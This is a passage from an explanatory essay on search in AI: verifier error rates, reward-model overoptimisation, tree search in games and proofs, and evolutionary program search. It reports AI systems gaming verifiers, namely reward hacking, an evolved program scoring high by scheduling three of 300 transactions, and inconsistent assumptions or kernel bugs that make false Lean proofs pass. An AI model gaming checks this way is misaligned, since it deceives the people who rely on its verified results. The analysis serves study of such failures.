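| Learned score | It resembles answers that people preferred | High scores for unusual bad answers | A fraction of a second |
| Majority vote | It is the model's commonest answer | Errors the model makes repeatedly | No separate check, but many attempts |

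A search needs both a generator that sometimes succeeds and a verifier that can detect success. The blogger mpreston argues that the monkeys' problem "was never the typing" but the lack of anyone to read the pages, and that AI advances fastest where an automatic check exists, as in software. The point about software is a good one, but even a perfect reader couldn't help monkeys who never type a page worth keeping.

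mpreston also writes that a compiler can't lie, because passing the test is the ground truth. A compiler, the program that translates code into a form a computer can run, establishes only that the code obeys the rules of its language. The code may still do the wrong thing, and so may code that passes its tests.

Verifiers can also reject right answers. Brown and colleagues took a collection of programming contest problems and ran its tests on solutions that it listed as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, some of these solutions failed, in some cases because the tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several. Wrong rejections do less harm in a long search, which may find another right answer, than when there is only one attempt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses a software agent that fixed 32.5% of a set of real bugs at the first attempt. Discarding the fixes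 that a language model judged doubtful lowered this to 25.1%, because some of them were right and the agent had nothing to replace them with.

### What a proof checker guarantees

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct the next day, after checking four things:

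1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this.
3. The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step of the proof is valid. Several checkers, by different programmers and in different programming languages, agreed.

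Only the first check requires mathematical judgement, and it concerns a short statement instead of 17 million lines. The others are mostly computing. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker processed the full proof in under 28 minutes. By contrast, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that when an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance problem in May 2026, the company sent the proof to outside mathematicians, nine of whom signed a 19-page companion paper.

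A valid Lean proof can still prove the wrong thing. If a theorem assumes that a number is both above 5 and below 3, any conclusion follows, and Lean will rightly accept the proof. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) gave such inconsistent assumptions as a simple way for an AI to make a proof look believable when it isn't. Rute also warned about added axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof, and thought each one makes a result twice as hard to trust.

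The checker can have faults too. Lean's release notes (2026) describe a bug, fixed in July, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. The kernel is the small component that has to approve every proof. Nanoda, an independent checker, didn't have this bug, but the person who found the bug showed that one proof could exploit both it and a different bug in nanoda. Two checkers are unlikely to make the same mistake by accident, but they offer less protection against a search looking for proofs that both will accept.

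Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that powerful AI models led to a short spike in discoveries of such bugs. In response, people wrote more checkers, of which there are now 36, and also checkers that are formally proven correct. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

### How many accepted answers are right

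Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, *T* the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and *F* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Of all attempts, a share $pT$ is right and passes, and a share $(1-p)F$ is wrong and passes. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

$$\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}.$$

The table assumes that the verifier accepts every right answer, so $T=1$:

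| Chance that an attempt is right | Accepted answers that are right, if *F* = 1% | If *F* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

A verifier that rejects 99% of wrong answers is excellent when the generator is right half the time, but nearly useless when the generator is right once in 10,000 attempts. For nine in ten accepted answers to be right in the second case, the verifier must accept no more than one in every 90,000 wrong answers.

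The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. It affects only the chance that the verifier accepts something. If the searcher submits one accepted answer at random, Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a right one after *N* attempts is

$$\frac{pT}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = pT+(1-p)F.$$

With *p* and *F* both at 1%, this gives 9% after 10 attempts, 44% after 100 and 50% after 1,000. Coverage at the same points is 10%, 63% and nearly 100%. A small search therefore does almost as well as it would with a perfect verifier, but the verifier's errors reduce success more as the search grows.

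### Weak generators and thin tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran an early test of this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used two collections of simple programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, which other researchers had extended with many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and treated the extended tests as the ground truth. Models from several families wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task.

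Programs by weaker models that passed the original tests were more likely to fail the extended tests than those by stronger models. One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned fractions into whole numbers. The original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers. For many of the weaker models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, so these models could not match GPT-4o however many attempts they made.

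Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a right program earns one point and a wrong one loses several. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. The limit is this small because an accepted program is then worth submitting only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. By the formula, with $T=1$ and $F=1\%$, that requires *p* to be at least about 4%. After several failed attempts at a task, *p* is probably low, so the searcher should give up on it.

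This study used models that are long out of date, and its tests were thin by design. But the limit follows from the arithmetic, so it applies to any generator whose verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers.

In October 2026, Iyengar reported that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. *F* was therefore far higher for the better model, perhaps because its wrong programs were nearly right. This can be consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' result, despite seeming to contradict it, because they measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which also depends on *p*. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, then by the formula 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be correct, compared with 95% of the strong one's. Because *F* can change with the generator, anyone who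 switches to a better one has to measure the verifier's errors again.

Iyengar turned the formula into a method for dividing a budget between more attempts, different models and more checking. The method uses a small set of tasks with known answers to estimate how often the generators and the verifier go wrong, then picks the division with the best predicted result. Across seven benchmarks, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule it was compared with fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one benchmark. The rule "always use the strongest model" fell 12 points short on a set of mathematics problems, because a small budget wasn't enough for even one attempt by that model.

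### When the easy discoveries run out

The limit tightens over time in a search that collects discoveries, since finding the same theorem again adds nothing. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a system that generates candidates, keeps those that pass a verifier, and learns from what it has kept. Let *M* be the chance that a candidate is both right and new, and *U* the chance that it is wrong. To keep the share of wrong items among new additions below *f*, the verifier's error rate must satisfy

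$$F \le \frac{T\,M f}{U(1-f)}.$$

Suppose that half of all candidates are wrong, the verifier accepts every right one, and the searcher tolerates one error in every ten additions to the collection. While 1% of candidates are new discoveries, the verifier can accept at most one in 450 of the wrong candidates. Once only 0.01% are new, it can accept at most one in 45,000. The same verifier may therefore work well in the first year of a project and fill the collection with errors in the fifth. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. Their result is a theorem about a simplified model, not a measurement of a real system.

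### Why more judges may not help

An answer that misleads one judge often misleads others, so combining checks helps less than it would if they were independent. Two independent checks that each accept 1% of wrong answers would both accept only 0.01%, and a searcher could reach any standard by adding more. In data that Iyengar analysed, eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a third of those answers were accepted by at least six of the eight.

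Using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single judgement raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The share of accepted answers that are right depends on *F*/*T*, which got slightly worse. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the accuracy of the final answer by up to 4.8 percentage points. The judges' errors were less alike on GPQA, so a majority could outvote them.

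Tests have the same weakness if they come from one source. *Verification Trap* (2026) examined programming tasks whose descriptions contained a false premise. A model wrote the tests used to select among 64 candidate programs. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 hardly changed how often a wrong program was selected even though a correct one was available. Adding tests doesn't help if they are all based on the same misunderstanding of the task.

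### Majority voting

When no verifier exists, a common method is to draw many answers and return the most frequent one. This works well when the wrong answers are spread out. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and never gives any particular wrong answer more than 10% of the time. The most frequent answer in a large sample will then almost always be right. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, the most frequent answer will almost always be wrong, even though each attempt still has a 30% chance of being right.

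As the number of attempts grows, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. *When More Sampling Hurts* measured this on 500 competition problems, with a small Llama model making 256 attempts at each. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% by about 64 attempts. On more than half of the problems that voting got right, fewer than half of the attempts were right, so voting depended heavily on the wrong attempts giving different answers from one another.

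Learned scores did no better in Brown and colleagues' experiments. Voting, choosing the highest-scoring answer, and combining the two all levelled off after one hundred to several hundred attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share that the best of these methods got right rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Later scoring methods have done better on some tasks. In Iyengar's data, choosing answers with a score that combined many verifiers gave the right answer on 86–93% of mathematics problems, against about 81% for language-model judges. On GPQA, though, the combined score did worse than a single judge.

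### Over-optimising a learned score

A learned score usually comes from a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. Its errors are a bigger problem in best-of-*n* sampling than you would expect from its average accuracy, because the highest score in a large pool often belongs to an answer that the model has overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

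The highest-scoring answer can be better than average even if the verifier overrates it. If a score equals true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. The winner's true quality then keeps rising with the number of attempts, though more slowly than its score. But true quality falls if some very bad answers get very high scores, because a larger search is more likely to find the verifier's rare mistakes, just as it is more likely to find rare solutions. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but outscores all the others. The chance of the search returning such an answer is 1% with 10 attempts, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000.

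Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge because having people judge so many answers would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then selected answers by the smaller models' scores and scored those answers with the gold model.

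To measure how hard a search selects, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the model's usual ones. Let *u* be the share of the model's answers that a given answer outscores. For an ordinary answer, every value of *u* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of *n*, the probability density is $n u^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ answers must all score lower. If no two answers tie, the divergence in nats is

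$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This comes to 1.4 for *n* = 10, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000, the largest search that Gao and colleagues ran. Ties make the true figure smaller. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the true figure never exceeds ln 2, about 0.7, while the formula grows without limit. A model with only two possible answers, both equally likely, behaves like this because selection can at most return the better one every time.

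Gao and colleagues found that true quality, relative to an unselected answer, closely followed

$$R = d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where *d* is the square root of the divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. They chose this form from searches of up to 1,000 attempts, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. If the peak comes at 100 attempts, for instance, a search with about five million attempts does no better than taking the first answer. Larger reward models and more training data improved the results. The gold judge was itself a model, however, so the experiment shows how one reward model departs from another, and people's judgements may differ from both.

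### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is to stop near the peak. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for finding it from a sample of answers with both scores and true ratings. True quality can change direction more than once as *n* grows, contrary to a theorem they state that it does so at most once. Suppose that, ranked by score, the bottom 90% of answers are bad, those between the top 10% and the top 1% are good, those between the top 1% and the top 0.01% are bad, and those in the top 0.01% are good. The chance of selecting a good answer is then 9% with one attempt, 70% with 20, 10% with 1,000 and nearly 100% with 100,000. A single peak is common, but a searcher should test the whole range of *n* that they plan to use.

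Another option is soft best-of-*n*, which picks an answer at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where *r* is the answer's score. A small $\lambda$ makes all the answers almost equally likely, and a large one makes the method ordinary best-of-*n*. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Soft best-of-*n* helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations.

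Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of unusual answers instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. When the prediction is far off, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model scores reliably, so the method subtracts a penalty from its score. The table gives the accuracy of a small Llama model at its best *n* and at *n* = 512.

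| Problems | Score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevents most of the fall on school mathematics. In the other two rows, ignoring the reward model's score worked better than using it. Penalising unusual answers also makes a correct answer less likely to be selected when it is itself unusual, as it may be in research.

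### Signs that a search is exploiting its verifier

An acceptance rate close to the verifier's false-positive rate is a warning sign. If a verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, 1,000 wrong answers will produce about ten acceptances. A searcher who gets twelve from 1,000 attempts has little reason to think any of them is right. Similarly, a first acceptance after a hundred rejections is about what this verifier would produce if every answer were wrong.

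The accepted answers may also share an odd feature. mpreston describes searches for the fastest racing car set-up that ended up in the part of the tyre model where its equations were least accurate. The resulting settings were best in the simulation but nonsense on the track, and an engineer who knew how tyres behave had to spot the problem. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs which passed the limited tests but failed the extended ones were also worse in other ways, such as following instructions about naming and comments. A drop in qualities that the verifier doesn't measure is a reason to examine the accepted answers more closely.

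The most direct check is to score a sample of the winners with a second, more reliable verifier that plays no part in the selection. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) does this by plotting the true quality of the selected answer for pools of 1 to 32. If the first verifier's score keeps climbing while true quality levels off or falls, the search has gone too far. For software, running the tests several times on the same program also helps. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different verdicts on the same program, so a long search will sometimes find a wrong program that passes by chance.

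A searcher can estimate *F* by giving the verifier answers that are known to be wrong. These should come from the generator in use, because its errors may be more convincing than another model's. If the verifier rejects all of 300 independent wrong answers, *F* is below about 1% with 95% confidence. More generally, if it rejects all of them, the bound is about three divided by the number of answers. The generator that is right once in 10,000 attempts needed a verifier that accepts at most one wrong answer in 90,000. To establish that, the verifier would have to reject all of about 270,000 wrong answers, which is feasible for a fast automatic check but not for a panel of experts.

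## Building a solution step by step

Best-of-*n* sampling evaluates only finished answers, which wastes work when a mistake could have been caught much earlier. If a generator has a 50% chance of getting each step of a 20-step proof right, it gets the whole proof right about once in a million attempts, so it writes about 21 million steps for each correct proof. If a perfect verifier checks each step before the generator moves on, each step takes two tries on average and the whole proof takes about 40. A thief opening Simon's safe saves attempts in the same way when each dial clicks at its correct setting.

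Checks on single steps are rarely faultless. With a verifier that accepts every right step but also a share *F* of the wrong ones, the formula for accepted answers gives each accepted step a $1/(1+F)$ chance of being right, so a chain of 20 is right throughout with probability $(1+F)^{-20}$. If a reliable final check rejects the faulty proofs and the generator then starts again, a correct proof takes on average

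$$40\,(1+F)^{19}$$

step attempts.

| Wrong steps that the verifier accepts | Finished proofs that are right | Step attempts per correct proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40 |
| 1% | 82% | 48 |
| 10% | 15% | 245 |
| 50% | 1 in 3,300 | 89,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,048,576 | 21 million |

A verifier that misses half of all errors still cuts the work by a factor of more than 200. Even with a verifier that misses only a tenth of errors, 85% of the finished proofs are wrong, so the final check remains necessary.

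### Trees and pruning

A step can also be correct without helping to solve the problem. The British Museum algorithm produced only valid lines, but nearly all of them were useless for proving the theorem in question. A searcher therefore has to judge which correct steps are promising, and go back to try others when those fail. Tree search does this by treating the starting point as the root of a tree and each possible next step as a branch.

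If every position offers *b* choices (the branching factor), there are $b^d$ ways to take *d* steps. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight half-moves ahead, four by each player, means examining $35^8$ positions, or about 2.3 trillion.

A method called alpha-beta pruning reaches the same decision with less work. Suppose a program is comparing moves A and B, and has found that the opponent's best reply to A leaves it with a score of 3. It then looks at B, and the first reply it examines leaves it with a score of 2. The opponent may have 34 other replies to B, but the program can skip them all, because B is worth at most 2 and A is better. If the program always examines the strongest moves first, it needs to examine only about $b^{d/2}$ positions. For eight half-moves that is $35^4$, or 1.5 million (the exact minimum is about twice that). This lets it look roughly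 twice as far ahead in the same time. With the worst ordering, pruning saves nothing, so it works well only if the program can estimate which moves are good.

A chess game lasts about 80 half-moves, so a program can't search from the opening to checkmate. It stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a rule that scores unfinished games, for example by counting the pieces on each side.

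IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined these methods with special chips that examined about 200 million positions a second. It usually looked about 12 half-moves ahead, and further when one move forced the next. At that speed, checking all $35^{12}$ sequences would take over 500 years, while a search with perfect pruning would take less than 20 seconds. The evaluation function covered about 8,000 features of a position, and its designers set many of the weights by hand with the help of grandmasters. Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge both to order the moves and to score the results, although people often call its method brute force.

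### Monte Carlo tree search

The same approach failed at Go, mainly because nobody could write a good evaluation function. Counting pieces gives a fair first estimate in chess, but all stones in Go are alike, and the value of a group can depend on stones at the other end of the board. The size of Go's game tree also contributed. A Go position has about 250 possible moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives $10^{360}$ sequences, compared with $10^{123}$ for chess, though neither tree could be enumerated.

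In 2006 researchers got round this with Monte Carlo tree search. To score a position, the program finished the game many times with more or less random moves and counted the wins. Typing monkeys could supply such moves, and the method works because a player with a better position tends to win more often even when both sides play badly. Go programs soon reached the level of strong amateurs, but they stayed well below professionals until learned judgements replaced most of the randomness.

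The modern version uses two estimates. The policy gives a probability for each possible next step, so it does the generator's job. The value estimates how likely a partial solution is to end in success, so it acts as a verifier for unfinished work. In each round, the program follows the path with the highest priority until it reaches a position it hasn't seen, estimates that position's value, and updates the averages along the path. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google DeepMind published in 2017, calculated the priority of a step *a* as

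$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average of the values found so far after step *a*, $P(a)$ is the probability the policy gives *a*, *N* is the number of visits to the current position, $n(a)$ is the number of those visits that continued with *a*, and *c* sets how much the program explores. The second term is large for likely steps that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries them more often.

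Suppose a proof has three possible next steps, A, B and C, and the policy assigns them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. In this example, *c* is 1, *Q* is zero for an untried step, and the first look at the position counts as one visit.

| Round | Priority of A | Priority of B | Priority of C | Step followed | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.14 | A | 0.1 |
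| 3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.17 | B | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.20 | B | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.22 | B | 0.6 |

In round 2 the program has already seen the position after A, so it goes one step further and evaluates the position it reaches. A's average falls to 0.15, so B overtakes it in round 3. If the program has to choose after five rounds, it takes the most visited step, B, whereas the policy alone would have picked A. The program hasn't tried C yet. If the values of A and B stay near 0.15 and 0.7, it will try C after about 55 rounds, so a low probability from the policy delays a step without ruling it out.

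AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program that learned its policy partly from human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in 2016. A previous version had relied on better judgement to make up for a much smaller search. DeepMind reported that it examined thousands of times fewer positions in its match against the European champion than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

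AlphaGo Zero shows how much search adds to a good policy. In DeepMind's tests, it had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when the network simply played the move it gave the highest probability. The network alone was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion, rated 3,144, but by the Elo formula, the 2,130-point gap means it would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program.

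In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture on reasoning models, Noam Brown cites AlphaGo Zero to argue for using more computation on each decision. Brown, now at OpenAI, had already found that this helped in poker. His group's program lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands in 2015, but its successor, which did much more planning during play, won in 2017.

### Why text is harder to search than Go

After these successes, many people expected tree search to do the same for language models. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried it and gave it up, as it explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on the reasoning model of that name. The researchers had the model divide its answers into steps, searched over the steps with Monte Carlo tree search, and used the answers they found to train the model and the value estimate, so that each would improve the other.

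They met two obstacles. There were far more possible continuations than in chess, so they limited how many the search could try at each point, and it then tended to get stuck on mediocre lines. They also couldn't train a value estimate accurate enough to guide the steps. The second obstacle is probably more serious, because Go also has far too many sequences to enumerate, yet a good value estimate made search workable there. Unlike moves in a board game, two continuations of a text can express the same idea in different words, so a search may use its compute on ten branches that all contain the same idea.

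DeepSeek had similar trouble with process reward models, which are learned scores for single steps of reasoning. Steps in ordinary reasoning are hard to define and check, and training against a learned score led the model to exploit the score's errors. DeepSeek cautioned that its failures don't show these methods can't work. It also found that tree search with an already trained value estimate can improve answers, but it couldn't reproduce the repeated improvement that had made AlphaGo strong.

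Other researchers have kept trying tree search. In *DeepSearch* (2025), each branch is a whole reasoning step instead of a token, and the search chooses where to continue by comparing unexplored branches from the entire tree. Its purpose is also to improve training.

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and many outsiders suspected that it ran a tree search while answering. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) argued that o1 instead writes one long chain of thought, and that any search happens in training, when the model tries many answers and learns from those that turn out right. The blog had earlier guessed that o1 used a shallow search with a check on each step. Both accounts were inferences from OpenAI's public statements, since the company hasn't published the method.

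DeepSeek's results make the simpler account more believable. Its model, which runs no tree search when it answers, solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition at the first attempt, compared with 79.2% for o1. A model can therefore reach o1's level without tree search, though this doesn't establish how o1 itself works.

A long chain of thought can still contain a search. The model tries an approach, finds a contradiction, goes back and tries something else. It acts as both generator and verifier, and nobody has to define the steps in advance. DeepSeek's model wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem on another set of competition problems, with fewer than 7,000 on easy ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Some chains got stuck on a wrong approach, so separate attempts still helped. With 64 attempts at each problem in the 2024 competition, the model solved 90% of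 the problems at least once.

According to Brown, o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Systems that organise many model calls now run for days or weeks. He notes that a chain of thought must run in sequence, so waiting time eventually becomes the limit. Parallel methods such as best-of-*n* are faster but use computing power less efficiently.

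### Proofs that a computer can check

Tree search has done better with formal proofs, where the steps are well defined and Lean can check each one. Checking also takes little time. In *Eureka* (2026), a public service that uses a language model to write Lean proofs, generating text took 86% of the running time and Lean's checks took 9%. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program modelled on the successors of AlphaGo, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, combined Monte Carlo tree search with informal reasoning and reached gold-medal standard a year later.

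But Lean checks only that a step is legal, so someone or something still has to judge whether it is useful. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on nine open Erdős problems that their most elaborate system had solved. AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none. A much simpler system solved all nine by having a language model write a proof, read Lean's error messages and revise the proof until it succeeded or the budget ran out. Smaller language models in the same loop solved none, so the loop worked only with a capable model.

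### Editing whole programs

A search can also keep complete candidates and edit them. Evolutionary program search begins with a working program and a way of scoring it. A language model proposes changes, a computer runs and scores the new versions, and the better ones become the starting points for further changes. Dawkins's Weasel program worked similarly but changed letters at random. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) points out that a language model's edits are "not random character flips" and reflect the program's logic.

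Google DeepMind introduced this method with FunSearch, which Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) presented as the first use of language models to make discoveries on open mathematical problems. FunSearch evolved single functions. Its successor AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) described as an evolutionary coding agent, can change entire codebases. In both systems, the evolved program is usually a method for finding the answer, and running it may involve a large search. In that case, the expensive language model only designs the search, and ordinary computing carries it out.

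AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 14 of 54 matrix sizes and equalled it for 38. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (August 2026) used it to tighten a bound on how fast very large matrices can be multiplied. Each new version of the program started from the best numerical solution its parent had found, so the search kept its partial progress as well as its code.

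Evolutionary search needs scores that distinguish better failures from worse ones, but a nearly correct proof fails Lean's check just as a hopeless one does. The elaborate system that Tsoukalas and colleagues built therefore had a cheaper language model compare unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and converted the comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

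### Evolution against plain sampling

AlphaEvolve made real discoveries, but they don't show that evolution was necessary. A fair test gives plain sampling the same budget, and several groups ran such tests in 2026.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an openly available evolutionary system, with two simple baselines on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, spending $20 per method on each problem. The first baseline sampled programs independently, and the second showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second baseline did so on six. The budget allowed only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a result on any single problem may be luck.

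Gideoni and colleagues found that the way they formulated a problem mattered more than the search method. On the uncertainty inequality, where lower values are better, all the methods improved the previous record only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When they reformulated the problem to cover a larger class of functions, all three methods they tested reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Hao Wang had found much the same thing in logic in 1958.

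*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) found that an evolutionary system used about six times as many tokens per candidate as independent sampling, because its prompts contain the current program and some of its predecessors. Comparisons that give each method the same number of candidates therefore give evolution about six times the computing. The paper compared three evolutionary systems with independent sampling on five tasks, using equal numbers of tokens. In 12 of the 15 cases, the two approaches finished within about 5% of each other. Evolution was 23–28% ahead in the other three, all on the Heilbronn triangle problem, which asks for an arrangement of points that makes the smallest triangle formed by any three of them as large as possible. On this task, edits to a good arrangement kept improving it long after fresh attempts had stopped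 helping.

These margins probably understate evolution's advantage, because when the budgets ran out, sampling had almost levelled off but evolution was still improving. However, one of evolution's apparent successes came from a fault in the verifier, which let a program for scheduling 300 database transactions score five times as high as the best independent sample by scheduling only three of them. Once Oved and colleagues excluded such programs, the advantage fell to 2%. Evolution makes such false positives worse because it copies whatever scores well. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick.

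Other comparisons favour building on earlier work, but with simpler methods. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, always asked the model to edit the best program so far and kept no other history. This was the strongest method on two of three mathematical problems, and no method was clearly ahead on the third. It set a record among published methods on one of the problems, packing 26 circles into a square, after about 7,000 responses from a fairly small model. Beck and colleagues gave each method the same number of responses rather than the same number of tokens, so sampling may have had a somewhat smaller token budget.

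Results with small budgets are mixed. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which concerns programs for managing mobile networks, evolution kept improving over 64 candidates, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) compared ways of spending 200 candidates. On one task, a single long evolutionary run did 1.15 times as well as independent sampling, but two runs of half the length did worse than sampling. This irregular pattern suggests that chance played a large part. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) found that the ranking of evolutionary systems depends on the budget. On one task, the system that was worst with a single run was best with forty.

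For proofs, evolution seems to have an advantage only on the hardest problems. On two of the nine Erdős problems, the elaborate system that Tsoukalas and colleagues built cost between a fifth and a half as much per solution as the simple loop. On most of the rest, it cost about twice as much. The choice of problems favoured the elaborate system, since it had already solved all nine.

In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) ran another simple loop on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. It settled 147 of them, while the elaborate system had settled 44, and both cost roughly $10 per solution. But the simple loop used a newer language model, so the search method may explain little of the difference. In a cleaner comparison on 100 of the conjectures, a more complex arrangement of the same models, with helper agents and a persistent memory, did no better than the simple loop.

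### Choosing between them

Sampling should come first because it is the easiest method to set up and provides a baseline for the others. If it finds a solution within the budget, no other method is needed.

Tree search is worth adding if the problem divides into steps and there is a reliable way to judge partial solutions. A searcher can test the judging method on old attempts whose outcomes are known. If it gives similar scores to the beginnings of successes and failures, tree search will add computation without guiding the search. But the table for the 20-step proof suggests that even a rough ability to distinguish them can greatly reduce the work on long problems.

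Evolution suits problems where finished candidates get graded scores and a good one can lead to a better one. A short calculation shows when to switch to it. After *n* independent samples, the next one has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of being the best yet, because each of the $n+1$ samples is equally likely to be the winner. If an edit costs as much as *r* fresh samples and improves on the best candidate with probability *e*, editing produces improvements more cheaply once *n* is greater than about

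$$\frac{r}{e}.$$

If an edit takes six times the resources of a sample and has a 2% chance of producing an improvement, that point comes after about 300 samples. This estimate is rough because it doesn't include the size of the improvements.

The chance *e* can also be close to zero. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for improvements to a published mathematical bound, with Lean checking every candidate. Of 103 programs, 88 reproduced the starting value and 15 failed. The language model made cosmetic edits and never changed the structure of the proof. If the edits were independent, this result puts *e* below about 3%. Anyone who gets such a result should look for another way to formulate the problem before running more generations.

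## Training the generator on what search finds

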